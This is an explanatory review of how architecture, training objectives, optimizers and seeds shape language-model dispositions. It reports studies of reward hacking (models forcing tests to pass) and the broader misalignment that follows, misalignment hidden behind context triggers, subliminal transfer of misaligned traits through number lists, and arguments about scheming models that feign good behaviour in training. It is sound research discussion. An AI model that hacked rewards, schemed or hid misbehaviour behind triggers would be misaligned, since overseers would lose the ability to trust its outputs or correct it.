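None of the matched results above covers flattery, deception or values, and the nearest evidence is about false statements. In *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?*, Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2024) ran 20 tests of *hallucination*, meaning output that is false or doesn't follow from the prompt, on transformers, recurrent models and hybrids. No architecture hallucinated more than the others overall, but they differed on two of the tests.

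In one test, a model must complete a well-known proverb with an unusual ending, and it fails if it gives the usual ending from memory. FalconMamba, a state-space model, scored 58.8, and Falcon, a transformer from the same family, scored 38.9. On the other test, which covers obscure facts, Falcon scored higher, with 17.5 to FalconMamba's 0.7. Google's recurrent and transformer models differed in the same directions. Huang and colleagues suggest that recurrent models memorize fewer facts and rely more on the prompt.

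These models didn't train on matched data, though, so the data could explain both differences. Pythia, Mamba and a recurrent model called Finch, which all trained on about 300 billion tokens, did not show the same split. Huang and colleagues think this was too little training for the split to emerge. A score of 0.7 is also so low that it may partly reflect the form of the answers, since the test accepts only exact matches.

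Even a clean result would be weak evidence about honesty. A model that gets an obscure fact wrong may not have learned it, whereas a dishonest model states something that conflicts with what it has learned. Instruction tuning made transformers more faithful to the prompt than it made recurrent models and hybrids, which suggests that the same post-training could affect architectures differently. But the data were unmatched in this comparison too.

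The known effects of architecture on memory, position, length and method could still change a disposition indirectly. Suppose a developer instructs a model at the start of a conversation not to flatter the user. A linear model that has trouble retrieving a birth year after 2,000 tokens might also lose track of this instruction and begin to flatter. If it behaved exactly like a transformer in short conversations, a test with only short prompts would miss the difference.

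Researchers could test how much architecture affects behavior by comparing how often Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid flatter, refuse or deceive in short and long conversations. The two models are well suited to this test because they share nearly all their pretraining choices except the architecture, and Merrill and colleagues also applied Olmo 3's post-training recipe to the hybrid. With only one pretraining run of each design, a small difference could be due to chance.

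## How much does the training objective change?

The training objective can determine whether a model can use a fact in both directions, and training on the same data with different objectives can shift a model's opinions by very different amounts. The size of these effects usually depends on the data, the architecture and the model that training starts from. In reinforcement learning, changing the objective also changes the text the model learns from.

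### Facts that work in only one direction

A model trained on "Alice's child is Bob" may correctly answer "Who is Alice's child?" but not "Who is Bob's parent?" Lukas Berglund and colleagues called this failure the *reversal curse*. It affects facts the model has to recall from its weights. If the sentence about Alice is in the prompt, strong models can often work out the reverse.

Next-token prediction is a likely reason. Training on this sentence makes "Bob" more probable after "Alice", but it doesn't make "Alice" more probable given "Bob", because "Bob" comes later. *Masked diffusion* models are instead trained to restore randomly hidden tokens from the text on both sides, so they sometimes have to predict "Alice" when "Bob" is visible.

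In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two diffusion models and three left-to-right models on facts stated in one direction. On a set of general facts, the diffusion models answered 81.5% and 35.0% of the reversed questions, while the left-to-right models answered at most 2.8%. All five answered at least 83% of the questions in the trained direction. Qwen 3.5, a reasoning model, answered every question in the trained direction and none of the reversed ones.

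These models differ in their pretraining as well as their objective, so the team also trained one-layer networks from scratch on short sequences. Each sequence contained one lowercase letter and its capital, always with the lowercase letter first. With sequences of 10 tokens, the left-to-right network learned the trained order almost perfectly but scored 0% on the reverse, compared with 43.1% for the diffusion network.

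Jeon and colleagues then kept the diffusion objective and the data the same and changed only the part of the network's architecture that represents position.

| Position encoding | Accuracy, trained order | Accuracy, reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% |

With absolute encoding, a token's position affects the information that other tokens retrieve from it, so what the network learns about "D" on the right only partly carries over to "D" on the left. RoPE and ALiBi use position only to set how much attention each token gets. The network then stores the support that "D" gives to "d" as one number and multiplies it by an attention weight. Suppose training raises the stored number from 0 to 4. If the attention weight is 0.5 in the trained order and 0.2 in the reverse, "d" gains 2 points in the trained order and 0.8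 in the reverse, although the network never trained on the reverse. Left-to-right training never changes the stored number, because "D" never comes before "d".

The objective matters a great deal here, but the size of its effect depends on the position encoding. With the same data, the diffusion objective gives anything from 11.5% to 99.8% across encodings. The diffusion networks can also attend to text on both sides, which the left-to-right network can't, so even the small test changes both the objective and part of the architecture. Other researchers have reduced the problem by changing the data instead of the objective, training on reversed text.

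### Guessing instead of "I don't know"

The objective may also help explain why models state falsehoods confidently. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never say anything false, but it would predict its training text badly, so pretraining moves the weights away from that behavior. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model that fits its training text well will make some errors even if the text contains none.

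The proof compares writing true statements with recognizing them. Take a mixture that is half true statements from the corpus and half random false ones. Use the model to sort them, by counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then

rate of false output ≥ 2 × sorting error − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ.

Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it classifies as true and their total frequency in the corpus. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because when the gap is large, just rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss.

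Birthdays show how the bound works. A person's name doesn't indicate their birthday, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. If the model can't sort right birthdays from wrong ones better than a coin toss for some group of people, its sorting error is ½ and the bound is 1 − 1/364 − δ, so nearly every birthday it states for that group will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues also show that if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

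The proof doesn't assume next-token prediction or a transformer, so its result also applies to a diffusion model that fits the same text. But the bound depends on how many facts appear only once, which is a property of the data. With the same objective, the bound would be lower for a corpus that repeated every fact many times.

Post-training could still teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because developers optimize models for tests that give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model is 10% sure of an answer, guessing has an expected score of 0.1 points, while "I don't know" scores 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score this way, and the tenth gives only partial credit for admitting ignorance.

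They propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With *t* = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. If the model is 80% sure, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should decline. If it is 95% sure, the expected score is 0.5 points, so it should answer.

This argument shows which behavior scores highest, but not how much of the guessing in real models comes from scoring. Measuring that would require training the same model under both scoring rules. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to preference training, where human raters often favor confident answers over hedged ones. That effect comes through the raters' choices, which are data. Luo and colleagues also made models decline to answer more often by rewriting some fine-tuning responses, without changing the objective.

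*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents this account alongside a more pessimistic one, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The two results are compatible because a model can avoid a false answer by declining to give one. Evidence also suggests that larger models can estimate reasonably well whether they are likely to be right. If so, many confident errors occur because models tend to answer even when unsure, not because they can't detect uncertainty, and a different scoring rule could reduce them.

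### The same preference pairs under three objectives

Post-training allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can apply several objectives to one set of preference pairs. Bhatia and colleagues did this with their pairs of supporting and opposing responses, which a large Qwen model had written for 9,453 prompts. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer the supportive responses, using three methods:

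- PPO trains a separate model to predict which response people would prefer, then lets the language model write its own responses and reinforces those with high predicted scores. It also penalizes the model for moving away from its fine-tuned starting point.
- DPO, which Olmo 3's developers also used, trains on the pairs directly, with the fine-tuned model as a reference.
- SimPO drops the reference model and largely stops pushing once the preferred response leads by a set margin.

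The table shows the change in the average probability of a supportive answer about immigration, along with results on UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset.

| Preference data | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that differ in stance | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| UltraFeedback | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |

On the pairs that differ in stance, the change in support ranged from none to very large, depending on the method. DPO increased support the most on those pairs but the least on UltraFeedback, so no method had the largest effect on both datasets. Comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows, because the two experiments may have started from different fine-tuned models.

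The settings of each method matter too. When the team weakened PPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model, the model's opinions shifted further. DPO's effect also depended on the model's existing views. When the team swapped the labels so that opposition to immigration was preferred, the model moved only partway toward opposition, probably because it had rarely opposed immigration before.

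The earlier finding that few of Gemini's safety-related properties come from reinforcement learning is based on a comparison of whole training stages. In *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the finished models. The tests covered moral dilemmas, harmful requests, a programming task on which the model could cheat, and 50,000 prompts from real users. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly.

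The comparison doesn't rule out that the later objectives could have changed these behaviors. Readers of the post pointed out that Google's safety training may have been weak, or that the tests may have missed what it changed. One reader also asked whether the fine-tuning data included the outputs of other trained models. If an earlier model learned a habit from a reward and then wrote fine-tuning examples, the reward would affect the next model through its data. Olmo 3's fine-tuning responses came partly from DeepSeek R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning.

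### A new reward also changes the data

In reinforcement learning, the data and the objective are hard to separate even within one training run. Suppose a model responds to poems with either flattery or honest criticism. It has one weight, *w*, and flatters with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)). At each step it writes many responses. Each gets a reward of 1 or 0, and training raises the probability of those that got 1.

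The gradient of a flattering response's log-probability is 1 − *p*. If only flattery earns a reward, the flattering responses, a fraction *p* of the total, contribute this gradient and the rest contribute nothing, so the average gradient is *p*(1 − *p*). With a learning rate of 4 and a starting flattery rate of 20%, the first step adds 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64 to *w*, which raises the rate to 32%. If only criticism earns a reward, the first step subtracts 0.64 from *w* and the rate falls to 12%.

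| Reward and starting model | Flattery in step 1 data | Flattery in step 2 data | Flattery in step 3 data | Flattery after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards flattery, starts at 20% | 20% | 32% | 53% | 75% |
| Rewards criticism, starts at 20% | 20% | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Rewards flattery, starts at 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The first two runs differ only in their reward, and they learn from the same mix of responses in the first step. By the third step, more than half the responses in one run are flattering, compared with 8% in the other. Changing the reward therefore also changes the training text, even when the prompts stay fixed.

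The last run uses the same reward as the first, but the model hardly changes because it writes almost no flattering responses for the reward to reinforce. Whether a reward produces flattery within a given number of steps depends on how often the model already flatters.

When flattering responses earn a reward of 1 and others earn 0, each step also has the same gradient as imitating the flattering responses the model has just written, scaled by how common they are. So a developer could describe the reward either as an objective or as a filter on the data. Researchers can separate the effects of the objective and the data by training on a saved set of responses under different rewards, but the model then no longer learns from its own changing behavior.

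### Random rewards

If the starting model matters this much, even a meaningless reward might change a model's behavior. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard problem set, rose 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it 29.1 points, and rewarding certain wrong answers raised it 24.1. The same spurious rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse.

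The team traced part of the gain to a habit from pretraining. Before this training, Qwen wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It was right in 61% of those answers and in 28% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Starting each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised Qwen's accuracy by 15 points without any further training, but lowered a Llama model's by 21.6 points. So the training seems to have brought out a useful habit that Qwen already had.

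A random reward favors no particular answer, so any consistent change in the model's behavior must have another cause. Shao and colleagues initially left that cause partly unexplained, but their February 2026 revision attributes it to *clipping*, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how much a token's probability can grow in one update. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 80% can gain 16 percentage points, while one at 5% can gain only 1. Random changes could therefore favor what the model already tends to do. When the team removed clipping, some runs improved and others got worse, apparently by chance.

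In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues suspected that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen never did this on a benchmark published after its release. The team then generated new arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also suggests that spurious rewards shift Qwen toward recalling memorized answers.

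Some of the improvement may also come from how researchers measured the starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen did much worse when they put the problem in a chat format, so part of the apparent learning was the model adjusting to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more generally that reinforcement learning should at least beat better prompting, which requires no training.

Contamination is unlikely to explain all the gains from random rewards. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report similar gains in some Llama and QwQ models, and calculate that clipping is too weak to provide a useful signal. They propose that random rewards do less damage to stronger models because these write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls the question open because the studies used different prompts,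 models and clipping settings.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested the starting model's role by training two checkpoints of OLMo 2 on the same saved responses and their random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from 5 billion tokens into midtraining. The table shows the average gains in accuracy on newly generated math problems, in percentage points, over 16 runs each.

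| Source of the responses | Gain of pretraining checkpoint | Gain of midtraining checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | +0.6 | +4.5 |
| Midtraining checkpoint | +2.9 | +13.7 |

Compared with the top left cell, changing only the responses adds 2.3 points and changing only the model adds 3.9. Changing both adds 13.1, more than half of which comes from the interaction between the two. These averages are uncertain because individual runs varied widely. In one run, the midtraining checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80% on responses written by the weaker checkpoint, although the average gain for that combination was only 4.5 points.

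The starting model also mattered when the rewards were correct. Two OLMo checkpoints both scored 3.5% before training, but their best runs under the same reward reached 8.5% and 55%. A developer who saw only one of these results might overestimate or underestimate the reward's role in teaching arithmetic.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the math questions with random tokens and again gave random rewards. When the prompt still told the model to solve a math problem and show its reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without that instruction, accuracy never got above 23%.

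### Rewarded cheating under a different instruction

An instruction can also change how a harmful behavior generalizes. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without doing the intended task, for example by writing code that forces the tests to pass. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) reports that models trained in this way to hack programming tasks also became misaligned more broadly, much like models others had fine-tuned on insecure code.

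Anthropic then kept the reward the same but changed the instructions, telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but the wider misalignment largely disappeared. Researchers call this technique *inoculation prompting*. It resembles the security-course framing that made training on insecure code much less harmful.

One plausible explanation is that the instruction changes which tendencies the reward reinforces. Rewarding a hack that the developers have forbidden could strengthen the model's tendency to act against their wishes in other situations, whereas a hack they have allowed is consistent with following instructions.

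So it would be misleading to attribute the misalignment to the reward alone. In Northcott's terms, rewarding hacking, compared with not rewarding it, has a large effect on misalignment under the first instruction and a small effect under the second. The developer could prevent most of the wider misalignment by changing either the reward or the instruction, but only a better reward would also stop the hacking. The models in the two runs may also have trained on different responses, since a model allowed to hack may write different ones from the start.

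Inoculation may work less well than tests suggest. Maxime Riché and nielsrolf argued in a February 2026 post that "conditionalization" confounds the results. A model could learn to misbehave only when its prompt resembles the training prompt, and would then look safe in tests that omit the inoculation instruction. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) similarly warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context. To check for this, a developer would have to test for sabotage and deception under prompts that closely resemble the training prompts, as well as under ordinary ones.

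## How much comes from the optimizer, the seed and a bias toward simple solutions?

Neural networks generalize largely because they are strongly biased toward simple solutions. In small networks, much of this bias is present before training, in how the architecture maps random weights to behavior. The optimizer can strengthen or weaken it. The seed usually has little effect on a model's average performance, but it can affect how the model behaves in cases where the training data don't determine the answer.

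### Why every learner needs a bias

A Boolean function of seven variables takes seven values, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. It has 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs and can return either value for each, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If a learner sees the correct outputs for 64 inputs, 2⁶⁴ functions, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, still match them. For any unseen input, exactly half of these functions return 0 and half return 1, so a learner that doesn't prefer some of them to others can only guess. Even after the learner has seen 127 outputs, two functions remain, and they return different values for the last input.

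The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner with no bias of this kind can only look up the cases it has already seen. The *no-free-lunch theorem* is more general. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves a version that averages a learner's error over all possible functions, counting each equally. With two possible answers, every learner gets half of the unseen cases wrong on average, so a learner that does better than chance on some functions must do worse on others.

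In practice, learners do much better than this because real problems aren't drawn at random from all possible functions. If we gave every possibility equal weight, Lattimore and Hutter point out, a thousand years of blue skies would be no evidence about the color of tomorrow's sky. So learning requires a bias that suits the problem.

### Measuring simplicity

The standard definition of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A very short program can print a million ones, but printing the results of a million coin tosses takes a program about a million bits long. No procedure can calculate this length for every string, so researchers instead measure how well a string compresses. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, wrote each seven-input function as a string of 128 outputs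 and measured the string's Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when patterns repeat.

They then filled a ten-layer network with random weights 100 million times, without training it, and recorded which function it computed each time. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity. A slower fall could make complex functions more likely overall, because there are about 2ᴷ functions of complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel and the network is equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity. If the probability fell only as 2^(−K/2), functions of complexity 40 would together be 1,024 times as likely as those of complexity 20.

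To test whether this bias explains generalization, the team weakened it by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. They trained networks with the strong and the weak bias on 64 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. When the correct function was simple, the networks with the weaker bias did much worse, even though that bias still made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. When the correct function was very complex, both kinds of network did badly. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the training inputs did no better than chance.

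A wider range of starting weights could also change how training proceeds, which would confound the comparison. But the bias itself is the more likely explanation, because Mingard and colleagues could predict the complexity of the trained networks' functions fairly well from the training data and the functions that untrained networks tend to compute. Networks with a wider range of starting weights also generalized worse on images of digits and everyday objects.

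Language models have a similar bias. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probability to number sequences that a short formula can generate, and that this bias was stronger in larger versions. GPT models with random weights were also biased toward simple sequences, so some of the bias exists before training. The paper also shows that real datasets from many fields compress well, which helps explain why one kind of network works on so many problems.

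The same preference can give wrong answers if the examples are badly chosen. In a case from Lattimore and Hutter, the inputs are the sixteen binary numbers from 0000 to 1111, and the correct answer is the first digit. If a learner sees only the first eight inputs, every answer is 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. With examples chosen at random, the same learner would probably find the right rule.

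### Does the bias come from the architecture or the optimizer?

If 99.9% of the weight settings that fit the training data computed a simple function, almost any method of searching for a fit would find a simple function, and the choice of optimizer would have little to do with it. This explanation is called the *volume hypothesis*. The alternative is that settings that compute simple functions are rare, and gradient descent is unusually good at finding them.

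Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this by training between 10,000 and a million small networks for each estimate. They used several variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) as well as SGD itself, which takes each step on a small random batch of examples. They counted how often training led to each possible labeling of some test examples, then estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would give the same labeling. The two frequencies agreed closely across several architectures and datasets, although the estimates for random weights varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. They concluded that the architecture is the main source of the bias and the optimizer makes smaller adjustments. But their estimates for random weights relied on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

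In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues instead sampled real networks with a "guess-and-check" method, which draws random weights until a network gets every training example right. With few training examples, these networks did about as well on new images as networks trained with SGD.

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced that result to starting weights that put SGD at a disadvantage. The weights were so large that once a network got every training example right, its loss was already tiny and training practically stopped. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD scored 83.6% in this setup and guess-and-check scored 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD scored 96.3%. Making the network wider helped SGD but not guess-and-check, so Peleg and Hein attribute that benefit to the optimizer. Making it deeper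 hurt both similarly, which points to the architecture as the cause.

Guess-and-check is infeasible with much more data, because almost no random network gets everything right. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) instead uses a method from statistical physics. A random walk through the possible weights avoids accuracy levels it has already visited often, which makes it possible to estimate how many networks exist at each level. The table compares two networks' accuracy on new images: a typical network that fits all the training data, and one trained by gradient descent.

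| Training images | Digits, random network | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random network | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture's preferences become more important as data increase. The accuracy gap between the optimizer's network and the random one shrinks in percentage points, but partly because accuracy can't exceed 100%. On digits, the random network made 1.7 times as many mistakes as the optimizer's network with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. So the optimizer's advantage clearly shrinks on only one of the two datasets. The networks were also small, and each weight could only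 be −1 or +1.

### The same data with another optimizer

The studies above mostly compare gradient descent with no optimizer, but a developer has to choose between optimizers. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that this choice affects which solution a network reaches as well as how fast it reaches it. In one of their examples, small networks learned to recognize the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. By the end, a network trained with Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives, was accurate only on the last pair. A network trained with Shampoo, which accounts for how weights affect one another, still recognized some of the earlier digits.

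Pascanu and colleagues discuss the objection that a change of optimizer can often be rewritten as a change of architecture. If we replace a positive weight θ in the network with φ² and train φ by gradient descent, then for small steps θ moves in proportion to its own size. A weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Small weights therefore tend to stay small, and the network ends up relying on a few large ones. Keeping the original architecture and having the optimizer multiply each gradient by the weight's size would have the same effect. We can therefore describe this preference as part of either the architecture or the optimizer. The practical difference is that someone fine-tuning a finished model can still choose the optimizer.

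Comparing gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimizer that some developers now use for language models, shows the optimizer's effect more clearly. The gradient for a layer's weights can be split into separate directions, each with its own strength. If two directions have strengths of 10 and 0.1, gradient descent moves 100 times as far in the first, while Muon moves about equally in both. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that gradient descent therefore tends to learn one pattern at a time, strongest first, while Muon learns them all together.

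One experiment compared SGD and Muon on images of handwritten digits with an extra pixel whose position also indicated the correct label. When the digit and the pixel conflicted, the network trained with SGD mostly relied on the digit, while the one trained with Muon mostly relied on the pixel. Making the pixel brighter reversed the advantage, because SGD then learned the pixel first. So neither optimizer is better in general at avoiding misleading clues.

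In a second test, small transformers learned to count in a circle from 1 to 8 in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The model trained with SGD handled steps of −2, which it had never seen, nearly as well as steps of 2, but the one trained with Muon did not, even though it had learned the training sequences. These are toy tasks, and Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to train large language models with plain SGD.

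In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-weight language model for 10,000 steps using each optimizer. The loss was 3.57 with Muon and 3.92 with Adam. In a separate test of factual knowledge, models trained with either optimizer learned common facts well, but those trained with Muon learned rare facts better. This suggests that the optimizer affects which parts of the data a model absorbs. The difference may also be in speed, since a model trained with Adam might learn the rare facts later.

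### What changes with the seed

In 2020, Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen showed that two models can score about the same on a standard test and still have learned different rules. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The team then tested the models on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the words match but the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

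A model can do well on the standard test by assuming that sentences with the same words mean the same thing, because few pairs in that test violate this assumption. The seed therefore influenced which rule a model learned. It may also have influenced which method each transformer learned for tracking rearranged objects.

Later work on pretraining found less variation in ordinary measurements. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Apart from a few outliers, the runs developed in very similar ways. Michaelov and colleagues also found that word probabilities were highly correlated between seeds.

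*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where averages over seeds are misleading. On artificial tasks that required handling longer sequences than those in training, some seeds succeeded and others failed, with few in between. With only one run at each model size, a capability can therefore seem to appear suddenly at a certain size, when the actual change is in the proportion of seeds that succeed. A disposition could vary in the same way, but none of these studies measured flattery or deception across pretraining seeds.

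### A love of owls in lists of numbers

A model's starting weights can also affect what it learns from a dataset. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues discovered *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any response that wasn't made up only of numbers in the right format. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on the remaining lists, without mentioning owls. The student named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

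A harmful disposition could spread in the same way. When the teacher was a model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, almost 10% of its student's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers. This happened even though the team had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect mostly disappeared when the student came from a different base model, so the numbers were not a code that any model could read. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data also destroys the effect.

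Cloud's team proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step toward some trait. If the student then takes a small step toward imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, its weights can't move away from the teacher's. If d is the change in the teacher's weights and g is the gradient of some output, the teacher's output changes by about g·d. Imitating that output moves the student's weights by an amount proportional to (g·d)g, and the part of that movement along d is proportional to (g·d)², which is never negative.

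Suppose a model has two weights, *u* and *v*, which both start at 0. Its liking for owls is *u*, and the number it writes is *u* + *v*. Training the teacher to like owls raises its *u* to 1, so it now writes 1 instead of 0. A student that learns to write 1 by gradient descent moves both weights equally and stops at *u* = *v* = 0.5, so it picks up half of the teacher's liking for owls from a single number. In a student with different starting weights, the number might be *v* − *u* instead. That student would learn to write 1 by moving to *u* = −0.5 and *v* = 0.5, and would like owls less than before.

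The theorem covers only one small step, and real fine-tuning takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) examined a version of the experiment in which a student learns to recognize digits by imitating teacher outputs that don't stand for any digit. The pull toward the teacher was weak, but it lasted throughout training and helped cause the transfer.

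The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect in two open models depended on the size of the small weight adjustment that LoRA trains. It was strongest at intermediate sizes and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. A Qwen model trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when there was no system prompt. Before this training, the rate was 8.9%.

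*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports, on the contrary, that the effect doesn't require LoRA or two models with the same starting weights, data, size or architecture. Some of this disagreement may come from differences in method. In one of the paper's two setups, the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities for every token, which carry much more information than a list of sampled numbers. Shared starting weights therefore seem helpful for the transfer but not strictly necessary. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) likewise describes the effect as most consistent when both models are derived from the same model.

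It is also unclear what the student acquires. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students sometimes pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's own. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that if the teacher prefers owls, a student that names owls more often may have learned that preference or may just have become more likely to mention owls in general.

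Still, the numbers alone can't explain the student's behavior, since the same lists affect one model and may leave another unchanged. Someone trying to trace the behavior to its data would find nothing by reading the lists or searching them for the word "owl". An attribution method that uses the student's gradients could in principle identify the lists as the source, because it takes the student's weights into account.

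### Would a scheming model be simpler?

Researchers call the behavior that worried Hubinger *scheming*. A scheming model behaves well in training only so it can pursue some other aim later. Researchers disagree about whether inductive bias favors schemers or honest models.

The counting argument for expecting schemers is that very few possible aims match what the developers intended, while a capable model with almost any long-term aim would have a reason to behave well during training. If training selects more or less at random among the models that behave well, it will probably select a schemer. Joe Carlsmith gives this argument some weight in *Scheming AIs* (2023), and puts the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed models that are capable of it.

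Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalize. Of the 2⁶⁴ Boolean functions that fit 64 examples, only one is right on every input and most do no better than chance on the inputs outside the examples, but trained networks often do well. Hubinger answered that we should count programs or settings of the weights instead of functions. Simple functions correspond to far more settings than complex ones, so this way of counting correctly predicts that networks generalize. But it also means that scheming is likely only if schemers take up more of the space of weights than honest models do, and a large number of possible aims isn't enough to show that.

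Hubinger argued in 2022 that a bias toward simple solutions might favor schemers, because a schemer can be simpler than an honest model. An honest model has to represent what its developers want, which may be complicated. A schemer can have any simple aim and work out from its general knowledge how to behave in training. But a schemer also needs to reason about its training and decide when to deceive, which takes extra computation. An honest model could also use its general knowledge to work out what its developers want, so it might need only a short pointer to that knowledge.

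The experiments on simplicity can't settle whether a preference for simple solutions favors schemers or honest models. Suppose a model's probability is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of its description in bits. If a schemer's description is 10 bits shorter than an honest model's, the schemer is about 1,000 times as likely. But if the schemer's extra reasoning adds 20 bits, its description is 10 bits longer and the honest model is about 1,000 times as likely. Nobody can measure the complexity of a model's aims that precisely. The experiments measured the complexity of short strings of answers. The results with Muon also suggest that the preference for simple solutions can change with the optimizer.

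The arguments also tend to treat training as a single choice among all possible models. But reinforcement learning starts from pretrained weights, which already make some characters more likely than others. A schemer that is simple to describe may be hard to reach from those weights by small steps, or easy to reach if pretraining has already supplied most of what it needs. If the outcome also varies with the seed, as it did for the 100 copies of BERT, finding that one model is honest would be only weak evidence about the next model trained the same way.

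## Why do comparisons of many models disagree?

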